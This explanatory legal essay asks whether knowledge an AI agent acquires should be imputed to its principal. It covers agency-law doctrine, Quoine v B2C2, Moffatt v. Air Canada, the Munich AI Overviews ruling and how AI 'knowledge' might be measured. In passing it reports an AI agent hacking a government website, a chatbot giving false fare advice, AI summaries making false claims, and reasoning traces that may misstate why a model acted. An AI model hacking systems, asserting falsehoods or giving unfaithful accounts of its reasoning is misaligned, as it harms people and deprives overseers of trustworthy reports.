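# When an AI agent learns something, should its principal be deemed to know it?

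## Why does the law treat one person as knowing what another knows?

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as shop assistants, estate agents, solicitors and company managers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an unofficial but influential summary of the rules American judges have developed case by case. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. Lawyers call that other person the agent, but "legal agent" is clearer where software is also called an agent.

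A legal agent's signature can commit the principal to a contract, and the agent's knowledge can also count against the principal. Under this second rule, called imputation, the principal bears the legal consequences of facts the agent knows, whether or not the agent passed them on. A company has no mind of its own, so without some such rule the law would have little basis for treating it as knowing anything.

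Courts developed imputation for human agents. Businesses now also hand work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal over several steps with limited human direction. These agents can come across facts that nobody at the business has seen. Whether the business should count as knowing those facts depends a good deal on why the law imputes a human agent's knowledge, and lawyers have never quite settled that.

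### A lien and a forgery

In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, DeMott (2003) explains the rule through two invented transactions. She was the Reporter for the third Restatement, which was then in draft.

Isabella, an art collector, wants land for a museum and hires Bernard to find and buy it. Bernard agrees on terms with the owner, Henry. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that a third party, Maisie, has a lien on the land (a claim against the property itself, typically as security for a debt). Maisie never entered her lien in the public records. Bernard completes the purchase without telling Isabella about the lien.

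If Isabella had known of the lien herself, she would have taken the land subject to it. Imputing Bernard's knowledge to her produces the same result, and Maisie can enforce her claim. Without imputation, Isabella holds the land free of the lien, and Maisie may have no remedy, since she took no part in the sale and Bernard owed her no duty. One could object that Maisie should have recorded her lien. DeMott replies that the missing record would not have protected Isabella if she had known of the lien, so it is hard to see why it should protect her when her agent knew. But here DeMott assumes that Bernard's knowledge is as good as Isabella's, which is what needs to be justified.

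In the second transaction, Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings to Junius as a Vermeer. Bernard knows it is a skilful nineteenth-century forgery, but Isabella, like Junius, believes it is genuine. Fraud requires a false statement of a material fact, made by someone who knows it is false, on which the victim reasonably relies. Bernard has plainly committed fraud. If the law imputes his knowledge to Isabella, she is liable for fraud too, although she told no lie and did not know the painting was forged.

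Junius could have sued Bernard without imputation. Imputation gives him a second defendant, Isabella, who may have more money. It also lets him ask to return the painting and recover the price. He could not ask this of Bernard, who was never a party to the sale and does not have the proceeds. Junius might also sue Isabella for breach of warranty, arguing that "this is a Vermeer" was a term of the bargain. That claim does not depend on what anyone knew, but it does not allow punitive damages, as fraud may.

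Imputation can also defeat the claim of a person who was lied to. In a case before the California Courts of Appeal (2014), a seller misstated a property's condition on a statutory disclosure form but told the buyer's agent the truth. The trial court awarded the buyer $100,000, but the appeal court reversed because the agent's knowledge counted as the buyer's own.

### The rule and its limits

The modern American rule is in section 5.03 of the third Restatement, quoted in Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011). It charges a principal with any fact that the agent "knows or has reason to know", provided that the fact is material to the work the agent has to do for the principal. The rule has exceptions for some disloyal agents and for facts that the agent must keep confidential for someone else.

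The materiality condition limits imputation to facts that matter to the agent's duties. Bernard's job was to buy land, so liens on the land were material to his duties. If Isabella's gardener had heard about Maisie's lien instead, the law would not have treated Isabella as knowing about it, because buying land is not part of a gardener's duties.

The U.S. Supreme Court recognized the exception for confidences as early as its December 1870 term, in *The Distilled Spirits*. The case concerned 278 barrels of spirits that a tax collector had seized in Boston. Someone had used false papers to withdraw a large quantity of spirits from bonded warehouses, pretending to ship it to Maine for export. One claimant, Harrington, said he had bought any such spirits innocently, through a man named Boyden. The trial judge told the jury that if Boyden had bought as Harrington's agent and knew of the fraud,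 Boyden's knowledge bound Harrington, and Harrington lost 50 barrels. The Supreme Court accepted this principle, provided the agent could pass on the knowledge without breaching professional confidence. DeMott gives later examples. A lawyer's knowledge does not count as a client's if telling the client would breach a duty to another client, and a North Carolina court declined to impute to an employer what the company physician had learned in confidence from employees.

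Imputation determines only who is treated as knowing a fact, while other law determines whether and when that knowledge matters. Kleinberger imagines a manufacturer whose chief engineer has known for five years that a widget is dangerously defective. Agency law determines whether the manufacturer is treated as knowing this too. Tort law determines whether knowingly selling such a widget deserves punitive damages, and makes the date of sale the relevant time for that knowledge.

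Formal notification differs from knowledge, which is a state of mind that a person may acquire without anyone intending to tell them anything. A notification is an act meant to change legal rights, and it takes effect when it reaches the right recipient. Suppose a contract requires 48 hours' notice of any delivery, and the supplier's shipping clerk phones the customer and reaches the night janitor. On Kleinberger's account, the customer has had its notice if the janitor had authority, or reasonably appeared to have authority, to receive such messages, even if the janitor told nobody.

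Imputing knowledge is also distinct from vicarious liability, the rule that makes one person answer for another's wrongful acts. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer pays regardless of what it knew. In Maisie's case, by contrast, Bernard has committed no tort against her, and only his knowledge passes to Isabella. The forged Vermeer case needs both steps, since the law must attribute to Isabella the false statement and the knowledge that it was false.

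### How much must the agent know?

Actual knowledge is awareness of the fact itself, but lawyers also recognise several weaker states. In *Baden v Société Générale*, an English court listed five grades of knowledge, from actual knowledge, through wilfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious, down to knowledge of circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry.

DeMott thinks the important distinction for imputation is between what an agent has reason to know and what an agent should know. In her example, Henry has his own agent, Dora, to sell the land. Dora notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations of a building. She knows that such sawdust is a sign of termites, but she looks no further because she does not want to delay the sale. Although she never saw a termite, she has reason to know that termites are probably there, because a reasonable person would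 infer this from the facts she has. The law imputes this to Henry, and he may be liable to the buyer.

Dora's conduct also comes close to wilful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. English judges in marine insurance cases use the term "blind-eye knowledge" for an owner who suspects that a ship is unseaworthy and deliberately doesn't ask. DeMott argues that if only actual knowledge counted, agents would benefit from ignoring anything they or their principals would prefer not to learn.

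Suppose that Dora never inspects the property, although inspecting it was her job. She has seen no sawdust and has nothing from which to infer termites. She has only constructive knowledge, meaning that she should have known about the termites and would have known had she done her duty. In DeMott's account, the law does not impute an agent's constructive knowledge to the principal. Henry may still be liable if he himself owed the buyer a duty to inspect and left the task to Dora, because her failure then puts him in breach. If he owed no such duty, Dora's ignorance does not affect him.

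The authorities are less consistent than this suggests. The second Restatement, of 1958, gave the example of a bank president whom a client employs to buy promissory notes. He buys a note that someone had obtained by fraud, which he would have learned if he had properly attended to his work on the bank's own committee. The client keeps the note free of the victim's claim, since the client had no duty to investigate. Kleinberger presents the third Restatement, with its "reason to know", as taking the opposite position. Under DeMott's distinction the two are probably consistent, because the banker had come across nothing that would have prompted an inquiry. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal*, an entry in a collection of principles of international commercial law, states an explicitly wider rule, attributing to the principal whatever the agent knew "or ought to have known".

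### Why knowledge travels upwards only

If instead Isabella knew the painting was a forgery and Bernard did not, Bernard could tell Junius in good faith that it was a Vermeer without committing fraud. Courts would not impute Isabella's knowledge to him. DeMott points out that otherwise agents would risk liability whenever their principals knew more than they did, which is much of the time. An agent has little means of finding out what a principal is withholding.

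Isabella is still liable if she keeps Bernard ignorant, knowing that he will mislead Junius, because her liability then rests on what she herself knows and does. DeMott compares this to Isabella handing Junius a published catalogue whose author had innocently made the wrong attribution.

The law attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but not the reverse. In *Knox-Tenn Rental Co. v. Home Insurance Co.*, which Kleinberger summarises, an insurer had to notify a hospital and its employed doctors separately to keep the right to deny them cover later. It told only the hospital, assuming the hospital would tell the doctors, and so lost that right against the doctors. A company's owner is also not treated as knowing something just because the company's agent knows it. When the sole shareholder of a company sold his shares and warranted that, to his knowledge, the company was breaking no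 regulations, a Minnesota court refused to treat him as knowing of a violation that the general manager knew about. The manager was the company's agent, and the company was legally a different person from its owner.

The rule that knowledge passes up from agent to principal has small exceptions. Some courts interpreting the federal statute on debt collection have treated a collector as knowing that a debtor has a lawyer when the creditor knows it, because creditors could otherwise defeat the statute by not telling the collector.

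### What justifies it?

In *Suit v. Woodhall*, a Massachusetts case of 1873, an agent for liquor sellers knew that the buyers meant to resell illegally. The court gave two reasons for treating a principal as knowing what an agent knows. The first is that the agent has a duty to tell the principal such facts, and the law presumes that he has done so. The second is that the agent "stands in the place of the principal". The two theories support slightly different rules.

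The second explanation treats principal and agent as one person. Scholars associate it with Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge and legal historian, and DeMott counts him as an influential proponent. But Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), quotes Holmes's objection that a judge "would blush" to tell a blameless defendant that he must pay because of a fiction. The two readings are compatible because Holmes thought the fiction explained the law he found but was a poor reason for keeping that law. He saw the fiction as left over from times when the person acting for another was often a slave with no legal standing of his own.

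Treating agent and principal as one person explains well why imputation is strict. If Bernard is Isabella for the purpose of buying land, it makes no difference how carefully she chose him. But then her knowledge should also be his, and it is not. One person also could not keep a confidence from himself, yet the law does not impute facts the agent holds in confidence. A defender could reply that a relation of part to whole can run in one direction. DeMott observes that a basketball team scores whenever one of its players does, though a given player does not score whenever the team does. The defender could add that the identity holds only for certain purposes, but then those purposes determine the result, and identity is just a name for it. In a later chapter, *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott calls the agent an extension of the principal's legal personality, and takes this to include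 knowledge of facts material to the agent's duties. That describes the law accurately enough, but it does not explain why the extension stops where it does.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who published a treatise on agency in 1839, championed the other theory, presumed communication. Agents have a duty to report what matters, and most of them do, but an outsider such as Maisie could seldom prove that a particular conversation took place, so the law presumes that it did. Most modern American cases rely on this theory, and it explains several limits that the identity theory cannot. An agent who owes silence to someone else has presumably kept silent, and an agent has no duty to report facts unrelated to the job.

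The rule does not rest on a presumption that Bernard told Isabella about the lien, because evidence can rebut an ordinary presumption. Isabella could produce a signed confession from Bernard that he never told her, and the law would still treat her as knowing about the lien. The result would be the same even if she showed that she had instructed him never to trouble her with such things, so that his silence breached no duty.

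Taken seriously, the presumption that agents pass on what they know would also impute too much knowledge to principals. The treatise chapter *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2* describes *Blackburn v. Vigors*, an English dispute over insurance on a lost ship. The plaintiffs had bought the policy in good faith through one set of brokers, but brokers they had used earlier knew something material. The Court of Appeal presumed that the earlier brokers had passed their knowledge on, and held the policy fraudulent. The House of Lords reversed, holding that an agent's knowledge binds the principal only in the matter on which that agent is acting. A later edition of Story's treatise, from 1874, even imputed the principal's knowledge to the agent, on the ground that principals have a duty to inform their agents. Modern courts have generally not followed it.

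A third argument for the rule is based on what principals would do without it. Mechem (1908), in *Notice to, or Knowledge of, an Agent*, found that the many reasons courts had given all came back to the injustice of letting a principal do business through an agent and escape the consequences that would have followed from doing it in person. Mechem quotes a leading case's objection to a person who can "keep himself ignorant, and yet all the while let his agent know".

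DeMott develops this into an account of control and incentives. Imputation cases mostly concern facts that a principal would prefer not to know. The principal chooses the agent, gives the instructions and decides what earns a reward. Bernard kept quiet because his commission depended on completing the purchase, and Isabella had agreed to pay him on that basis. She did not need to say "don't tell me", because an agent can infer that from the terms of the job. Imputation removes the need for Maisie to prove an unspoken understanding between Isabella and Bernard, which she could hardly do.

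Imputation also stops principals from waiting to see how things turn out. Without it, Isabella could keep a Vermeer's price if Junius never discovered the forgery, and claim that only Bernard knew if he did. DeMott calls this "heads I win, tails you lose". Imputation makes it better for Isabella to learn of the forgery early, while she can still withdraw or renegotiate, and gives her reason to choose and supervise her agents carefully.

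DeMott thinks the argument is at least as strong for organisations, where those in charge might otherwise arrange for awkward facts to stay with employees who never deal with outsiders. Kleinberger takes an example from the third Restatement. An executive applying for liability insurance asks all her senior colleagues whether they know of any potential claims, hears of none, and signs a statement that the company knows of none. The company's risk assessment coordinator knows of one but has neglected to mention it. Although no one was trying to hide anything, the statement is false because the coordinator's knowledge counts as the company's, and the insurer is entitled to a remedy.

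That example also shows a drawback of DeMott's account. The law imputes an agent's knowledge to a principal who took every reasonable precaution, just as it does to one who hinted that silence would be welcome. She accepts that this can look unfair and defends it mainly by arguing that it would be harder to inquire into fault in each case. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns the cost of litigation and has little to do with temptation. Temptation also doesn't explain why imputation sometimes helps a principal, as when facts known to the agent show that the agent acted reasonably. Identity explains that more easily. And when Bernard sells the forgery in league with the forger, his motives have little to do with anything Isabella arranged, yet the law still imputes his knowledge to her as against Junius. To explain that result, DeMott has to rely on a different consideration, that Isabella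 chose Bernard and presented him to buyers as her representative.

Dalley would put that last consideration at the centre. In her theory, a person who chooses to act through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice and in return keeps the benefits. She develops the theory mainly for contracts and torts, but it extends fairly easily to knowledge. It accounts for the favourable facts and the blameless principal. It also explains the one-way rule, since Isabella chose to use Bernard, not the reverse. The theory has more trouble explaining how the law treats confidences. Anyone who hires an experienced lawyer can foresee that the lawyer will know other clients' secrets, yet the law does not impute those secrets to the person hiring.

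Legislatures can also decide that the drawbacks of imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal are too great. The Revised Code of Washington's *Imputed knowledge and notice* (2019), which applies to real-estate brokerage, does not treat a principal as knowing facts that only the agent knows, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. If Bernard were a broker in Washington State, Isabella would probably keep her land free of Maisie's lien.

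## Does the law count an AI system as an agent?

Bernard's knowledge counts against Isabella because he is her legal agent. If she has software find and buy the land instead, she has no agent under present American law. The American Law Institute took the position, in a comment to section 1.04 of the third Restatement, that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this the apparent consensus but lists scholars on both sides.

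The Institute reasoned that both roles require a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Companies qualify because legislation makes them legal persons, but animals, objects and programs do not. The definition of agency also requires the agent to consent. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that people build and launch a program without its ever agreeing to anything. Fiduciary duties, which oblige an agent to put the principal's interests first, also fit software badly. Courts enforce them by making disloyal agents forfeit pay or pay damages, but a program has no money and does not fear losing it.

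The law requires an agent to be a person but requires little else. A child can bind a parent to a contract even when the child could not make a binding contract alone. In a Restatement example, a parent lets a child shop online. The child can be the parent's agent, but the computer cannot, because it is not a person. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue, however, that even a child must understand enough to agree to the task.

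Section 5.03 imputes facts that an agent knows, so it does not directly apply to AI agents. If Isabella's software finds Maisie's lien, Maisie cannot simply cite the rule that would have helped her if Bernard had found it. She needs a court to extend that rule by analogy, or another way to reach the same result.

The Institute wrote only that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them, and Kolt takes "at present" to allow for a different rule as technology advances. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999. Its drafters made a similar reservation, writing that if programs came to act autonomously and not just automatically, courts could interpret the Act's term "electronic agent" accordingly.

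### Software as an instrument

If a program is only an instrument, its user acts through it much as one acts through a telephone. Seng and Tan defend this view with an example from the Restatement. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from the neighbourhood shop, on the understanding that he will pay later. If the dog fetches beer on its own initiative, the man still owes for it. He has made the purchase himself, using the dog, which is not his legal agent.

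Courts reasoned this way about machines long before AI. In 1933 an American court found that a coin-operated gas meter could make a sale without human involvement, and an English court later held that a garage made parking contracts through its ticket machine. The theory also covers accidents. Seng and Tan would hold the user liable in negligence for failing to take care in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring the software. This claim concerns the user's own carelessness, so nobody has to decide whether the software did wrong.

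Part of Seng and Tan's argument is out of date. In 2021 they wrote that AI systems could not handle an arbitrarily wide range of tasks, including novel ones, and had no true autonomy. Desai and Riedl, who also regard AI agents as tools, now describe those built on language models as having no discrete limits to the actions they can generate. But Seng and Tan's legal argument does not depend on their technical one, because they maintain that even a conscious machine could not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person.

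Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, supports the theory. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he said he would resist the idea that such systems "have wills and desires of their own". He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but in many cases the audit trails would show that someone had instructed them. He compared the person responsible to a man wielding a hammer. In remarks quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he added that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone tells it to do.

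These remarks indicate how an enforcement agency, which by the end of that month was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, may approach its cases, but they do not bind a court. They are most persuasive on Ferguson's own version of the facts, in which a person gave the order. They are less persuasive when an AI system finds information its principal lacked, which a hammer cannot do.

That is the main difficulty with the instrument theory. It explains why an AI agent's acts count as its user's acts, but it offers no obvious way to treat what the agent discovers as the user's knowledge. If the dog passes a burning house on its way to the shop, its owner does not thereby know about the fire. The law professor Paul Ohm described a related problem to a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026. As Zweifel-Keegan reports, Ohm agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but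 doubted that hacking laws could easily make anyone liable for what the agents do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If the AI agent is a tool, a prosecutor can treat its access as a person's act, but must still prove that a person had the required intention.

### Borrowing the rules of agency

Agency law already has a rule about knowledge, which is one reason to borrow from it. The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White made the fullest case for doing so in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They started from the discretion that users give software. Someone who uses software to make contracts sets limits and lets it decide within them, sometimes differently from how the user would have. Agency law deals with this through the concept of authority, and Chopra and White thought a program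 could have authority to make contracts without being a legal person.

Chopra and White argued that this would put losses in the right place. Suppose someone uses a bidding program run by eBay to bid up to a set maximum. The user may type in the wrong maximum, the program may enter a contract the user never authorised, or a software fault may produce a bid that breaks the user's rules. Chopra and White would make the user bear the loss from the typing error but let the losses from the other two errors pass to eBay, which has the most control over the program. They claimed that the user would bear all these losses under the instrument theory.

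Seng and Tan answer that there are several programs, one each for the seller, the bidder and eBay, and that each is an instrument of the party it serves. Seller and bidder then bear the losses from their own wrong instructions and unwise choices, and eBay bears the losses from malfunctions. For malfunctions and mistyped bids, the two theories give nearly the same results. The choice between them matters more for knowledge. Chopra and White can extend imputation to software by analogy, and they do so with their own account of what it means for a program to know something, while an instrument theorist has no existing rule to extend.

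The concept of authority raises a serious objection to the analogy. A principal is not generally liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so a company could say that its AI agent had exceeded its authority, leaving the victim with a claim against software. Under the instrument theory, the company would have no such excuse. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, concludes that agency stops being useful just where AI systems become fast, autonomous and opaque enough to cause the hardest cases. Shawn Bayern, another critic, thinks agency law would only add new ambiguities to the law on unexpected behaviour by algorithms.

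More recent authors have tended to use agency law's questions without applying its rules. Kolt uses agency law to analyze problems such as an AI agent knowing things its user does not, and expressly does not examine how courts would apply the doctrine to AI agents. Desai and Riedl reject applying it directly. They use it to identify harms that engineers can then try to prevent, for example by limiting what an AI agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other companies' systems.

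Desai and Riedl write that a human agent has a duty to report but "great room to disobey", whereas developers can build software to report "with little room to disobey". If they are right, the old presumption that agents pass on what they know would suit software better than it suited Bernard. But they may be too confident about systems whose behaviour developers cannot fully specify, a limit they acknowledge for agents built on language models. Courts would also still need a rule for cases where software built to report fails to do so.

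### Holding a company to its system's words

Courts can often avoid the question. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries Google's AI writes in response to searches. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts that the summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names. The court granted an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

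Google sought the protection that German and EU law gives to search engines and to companies that host other people's material. The court refused because it regarded the summaries as Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own words, that they made claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as search results would leave the people they harmed without a remedy. The law firm SKW Schwarz, comparing this with a second German decision, says the provider is in the same position as someone who had written the text.

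Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host's protection depends partly on its not knowing that the material is illegal. Because the material was Google's own, Google could not claim that protection, and its ignorance was no defence to the injunction. The court therefore did not need to call the AI system Google's agent or ask what either knew.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, Air Canada did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible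 for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

Moffatt's negligence claim depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate, so he did not have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew the advice was wrong. Junius would have to prove more if an AI agent sold him Isabella's forged Vermeer and he sued her for fraud. He could probably treat "this is a Vermeer" as Isabella's own statement on the reasoning of either case, but he would also have to show that she knew it was false.

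### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided a case that depended on knowledge, although no human knew of the trades as they happened.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed many of the orders on it itself, using a program that drew on prices from other markets. B2C2 traded there with software written largely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. In April 2017 Quoine changed its systems and, through an oversight, cut its program off from outside prices, and most of the orders disappeared. Boonen had given B2C2's software fallback prices for when it lacked market data, so it offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Meanwhile, Quoine's system had begun closing the positions of customers who had traded on borrowed money, and it bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin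 for about 309 ether.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was mistaken about a fundamental term if the other party knew of the mistake. Singapore's courts had applied the doctrine in an earlier case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall*, in which a website sold laser printers at absurdly low prices. But the buyers in that case were people, so a court could ask what they were thinking when they ordered.

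Four of the five judges in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's knowledge. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority thought they only carried out what their programmers had decided. The judges therefore asked whether, between writing the software and the trades taking place, Boonen knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They found that he had not set the price for that purpose. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

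Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades, because he thought it wrong to make the case depend entirely on what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

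The majority's method follows naturally from the instrument theory. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act had already explained that when machines make a contract, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The method was workable in *Quoine* because Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, so a court could sensibly ask him why.

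It works much less well when an AI agent learns something that no programmer knew. Suppose Isabella's AI agent reads through Henry's correspondence before buying the land and finds a letter about Maisie's lien. Neither the engineers who trained the underlying model nor Isabella, who typed the request, has heard of Maisie. A court that examines their minds will find no knowledge of the lien, so Isabella will take the land free of it. She could not have done so if Bernard had read the letter. Considering what the programmer knew up to the moment of sale, as the majority did, does not help if no programmer learns of the lien by then.

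The assumption of determinism is also a problem for agents built on language models, which can take different steps in response to the same request. Even their developers often cannot predict which steps they will take. Simon Thorley, the trial judge in *Quoine*, based his reasoning on programs that do only what they have been programmed to do, and left the law to develop for AI that might be described as having a mind of its own.

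Lord Mance's question works better for Maisie's letter, since a reasonable person who had read it would have known about the lien. But he was dealing with a price so extreme that almost any trader would have noticed it. An AI agent may read ten thousand of Henry's documents in an afternoon, and only one attachment may mention the lien. A court using his test would have to decide whether to assume that the reasonable person has read all ten thousand, or only the few that a human buyer would have opened.

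## What would it take for an AI agent to know a fact?

One of the ten thousand documents that Isabella's AI agent can access mentions Maisie's lien. A court that wants to extend imputation to software must first decide whether the agent knows about the lien. The usual picture of knowledge as a fact present to someone's mind doesn't help much, since nobody can say whether software has a mind.

### Information the agent can use

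Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* starts from how people already talk about knowledge. In *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, Chopra repeats an example that he and White took from the philosopher Andy Clark. A man in the street, asked if he knows the time, says "Yes" while still reaching for his phone. He has not looked yet, but he can get and use the information so easily that his answer seems true.

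On their analysis, an artificial agent knows a fact if the fact is true, the agent has ready access to it, the agent can use it to do its job, and the agent acquired it by a reliable process. Amazon's website knows a customer's address in this sense. The address is correct, the database returns it quickly, the site uses it to send books to the right house, and reasonably bug-free code put it in the database.

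An agent does not have ready access to a fact that it could work out only in theory. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper on how AI systems model what they and others believe, describes two hypothetical chess programs that know the rules. Chess is a finite game, so the rules determine whether White can force a win, and the programs conclude that they must know the answer. They don't know it, because no foreseeable computer could search every possible game.

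Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, would treat the software as the principal's legal agent, able to acquire knowledge on the principal's behalf. The law would then impute the software's knowledge to the principal under the ordinary rules, including their exception for confidences. Chopra rejects what he calls an "automation screen", the defence that no human took part. Google used this defence to answer complaints about its scanning of Gmail messages, and the US government said much the same in 1995 about monitoring traffic on Harvard's network. Chopra objects that a program that has someone's data can process it or pass it on, whether or not a person ever looks.

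A court that follows the Restatement would not take this further step, because the Restatement does not accept software as a legal agent. The court could still use the four conditions to decide what the software had found, and then look for another basis for attributing it to the principal.

None of this requires claiming that AI agents are conscious. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, argue that judges can only go by performance. If a shop's software emails the buyer the correct details and accurately updates the seller's records, it has all the "mental" states that contract law requires. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise conclude that the law can give effect to artificial agency without granting AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral standing.

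The drawback is that these conditions are easy to meet, so even a thermostat arguably knows the temperature of the room. This is tolerable because the law imputes to the principal only facts that are material to the agent's duties, but whether an agent knows a fact still depends heavily on what counts as ready access.

### Where the fact sits

Desai (2026) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition of a rational agent, which separates what an agent perceives from its built-in knowledge. A language model's built-in knowledge comes from its training data. If that data included a local newspaper's only report of Maisie's lien, the model would barely have access to the fact, because it does not keep the article as a file it can consult, and nobody could predict whether a question about Henry's land would elicit it. Models can retrieve common facts more reliably. Any capable model can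 identify sawdust around a building's foundations as a sign of termites, so an AI agent that examines a photograph of such sawdust has reason to know about the termites, as Dora did.

An AI agent that can search a database merely has access to a fact in it until a search returns that fact. Amazon seems to know its customers' addresses, even though they are stored in a database, because its site looks up the address whenever it fills an order. Isabella's agent, by contrast, could complete her purchase without ever finding a particular letter in Henry's archive. If Isabella herself owed someone a duty to search the archive, she may be liable for breaching it, just as Henry may be liable if Dora skips an inspection he owed the buyer. That liability does not depend on imputation.

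The best candidate for actual knowledge is a fact in the agent's current context, which is the text the model is working on at a given moment, including its instructions, any documents it has opened and the results of its searches. If the letter is there and the agent drafts an email asking Henry about the lien, we would naturally say that the agent knows about the lien. But a model can act as if a sentence in its context were absent. "Reason to know" then fits better, because a reasonable person with the letter in front of them would infer that there was a lien. Section 5.03 imputes both actual knowledge and reason to know, so Maisie wins either way, but Junius, suing for fraud, would need to show more than reason to know.

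This suggests an answer to the difficulty with Lord Mance's test in *Quoine*. The reasonable person should be assumed to have read whatever the agent loaded into its context, but not everything the agent could have opened. Isabella would then be deemed to know more than if she had sent Bernard, who could not have read ten thousand documents in an afternoon. That seems fair, since she also benefits from the agent's faster reading.

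Some agents also save notes for later tasks. The agent had actual knowledge of the lien when it wrote a note about it, and it has that knowledge again whenever its software loads the note into the context. In between, the note is like any other item in a database. If the agent sees only a heading such as "title problem, Henry's land" and does not open the note, then, like Dora, it has reason to know of the lien.

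The simplest case is when the agent reports the fact to a human employee. If the employee reads the report, they have actual knowledge, and the ordinary rule applies without any theory of what software knows. If they don't open it, they only have access to the fact, unless the subject line reveals it.

### Invented facts and unreliable reasons

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning discusses Maisie's letter, it is good evidence of actual knowledge at that moment, but both the reasoning and the answer can be wrong.

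Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible statements that are false. If Isabella's agent reports a lien that does not exist, it knows of no lien under Chopra and White's conditions. If it makes up a lien and one happens to exist, the report is true by chance, which is not knowledge either. The case is harder when the agent has the letter in its context but reports that the title is clear. Requiring a reliable process is awkward here, because an agent that makes more mistakes then knows less, and the law can impute less to its principal. The "reason to know" standard avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would infer from the letter, however badly the agent read it.

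Reasoning traces raise another problem because it is often unclear whether they contribute to a model's decision or are just by-products (Perrier 2025, *Operationalising Extended Cognition*). An agent might write that it chose Henry's land for the price when something else in its instructions was the deciding factor.

This matters more for motive than for knowledge. If the trace accurately describes the letter, the agent had the information, whether or not the information affected its choice. A trace that omits the lien proves much less, since a model may use information without writing it down. A court could therefore check a trace against the documents in the context and accept it as evidence of what information the agent had, but give little weight to what it omits.

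### Putting a number on knowledge

Perrier proposes a way to measure what a company knows. He starts from the premise that a board that could have found a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse for ignorance than one that would have needed archivists for months. In a toy simulation, he gave two companies the same 62 invented documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. The company that searches by keyword is likely to miss these documents, while the one that searches by meaning and checks the results with a language model is likely to find them. By his measure, the two companies can know different things even though their files are identical.

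He gives each method of establishing a fact a score between 0 and 1:

score = [1 / (1 + T/t*)] × (1 − total error)

T is the expected time the method takes, and t* is a reference time that depends on the context. The total error combines the chances that the search misses the document or returns a wrong one, that the model misstates what it found, and that the final check fails. If these errors are independent, the total is 1 minus the product of the three stages' chances of success. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a legal threshold, which may vary with the stakes.

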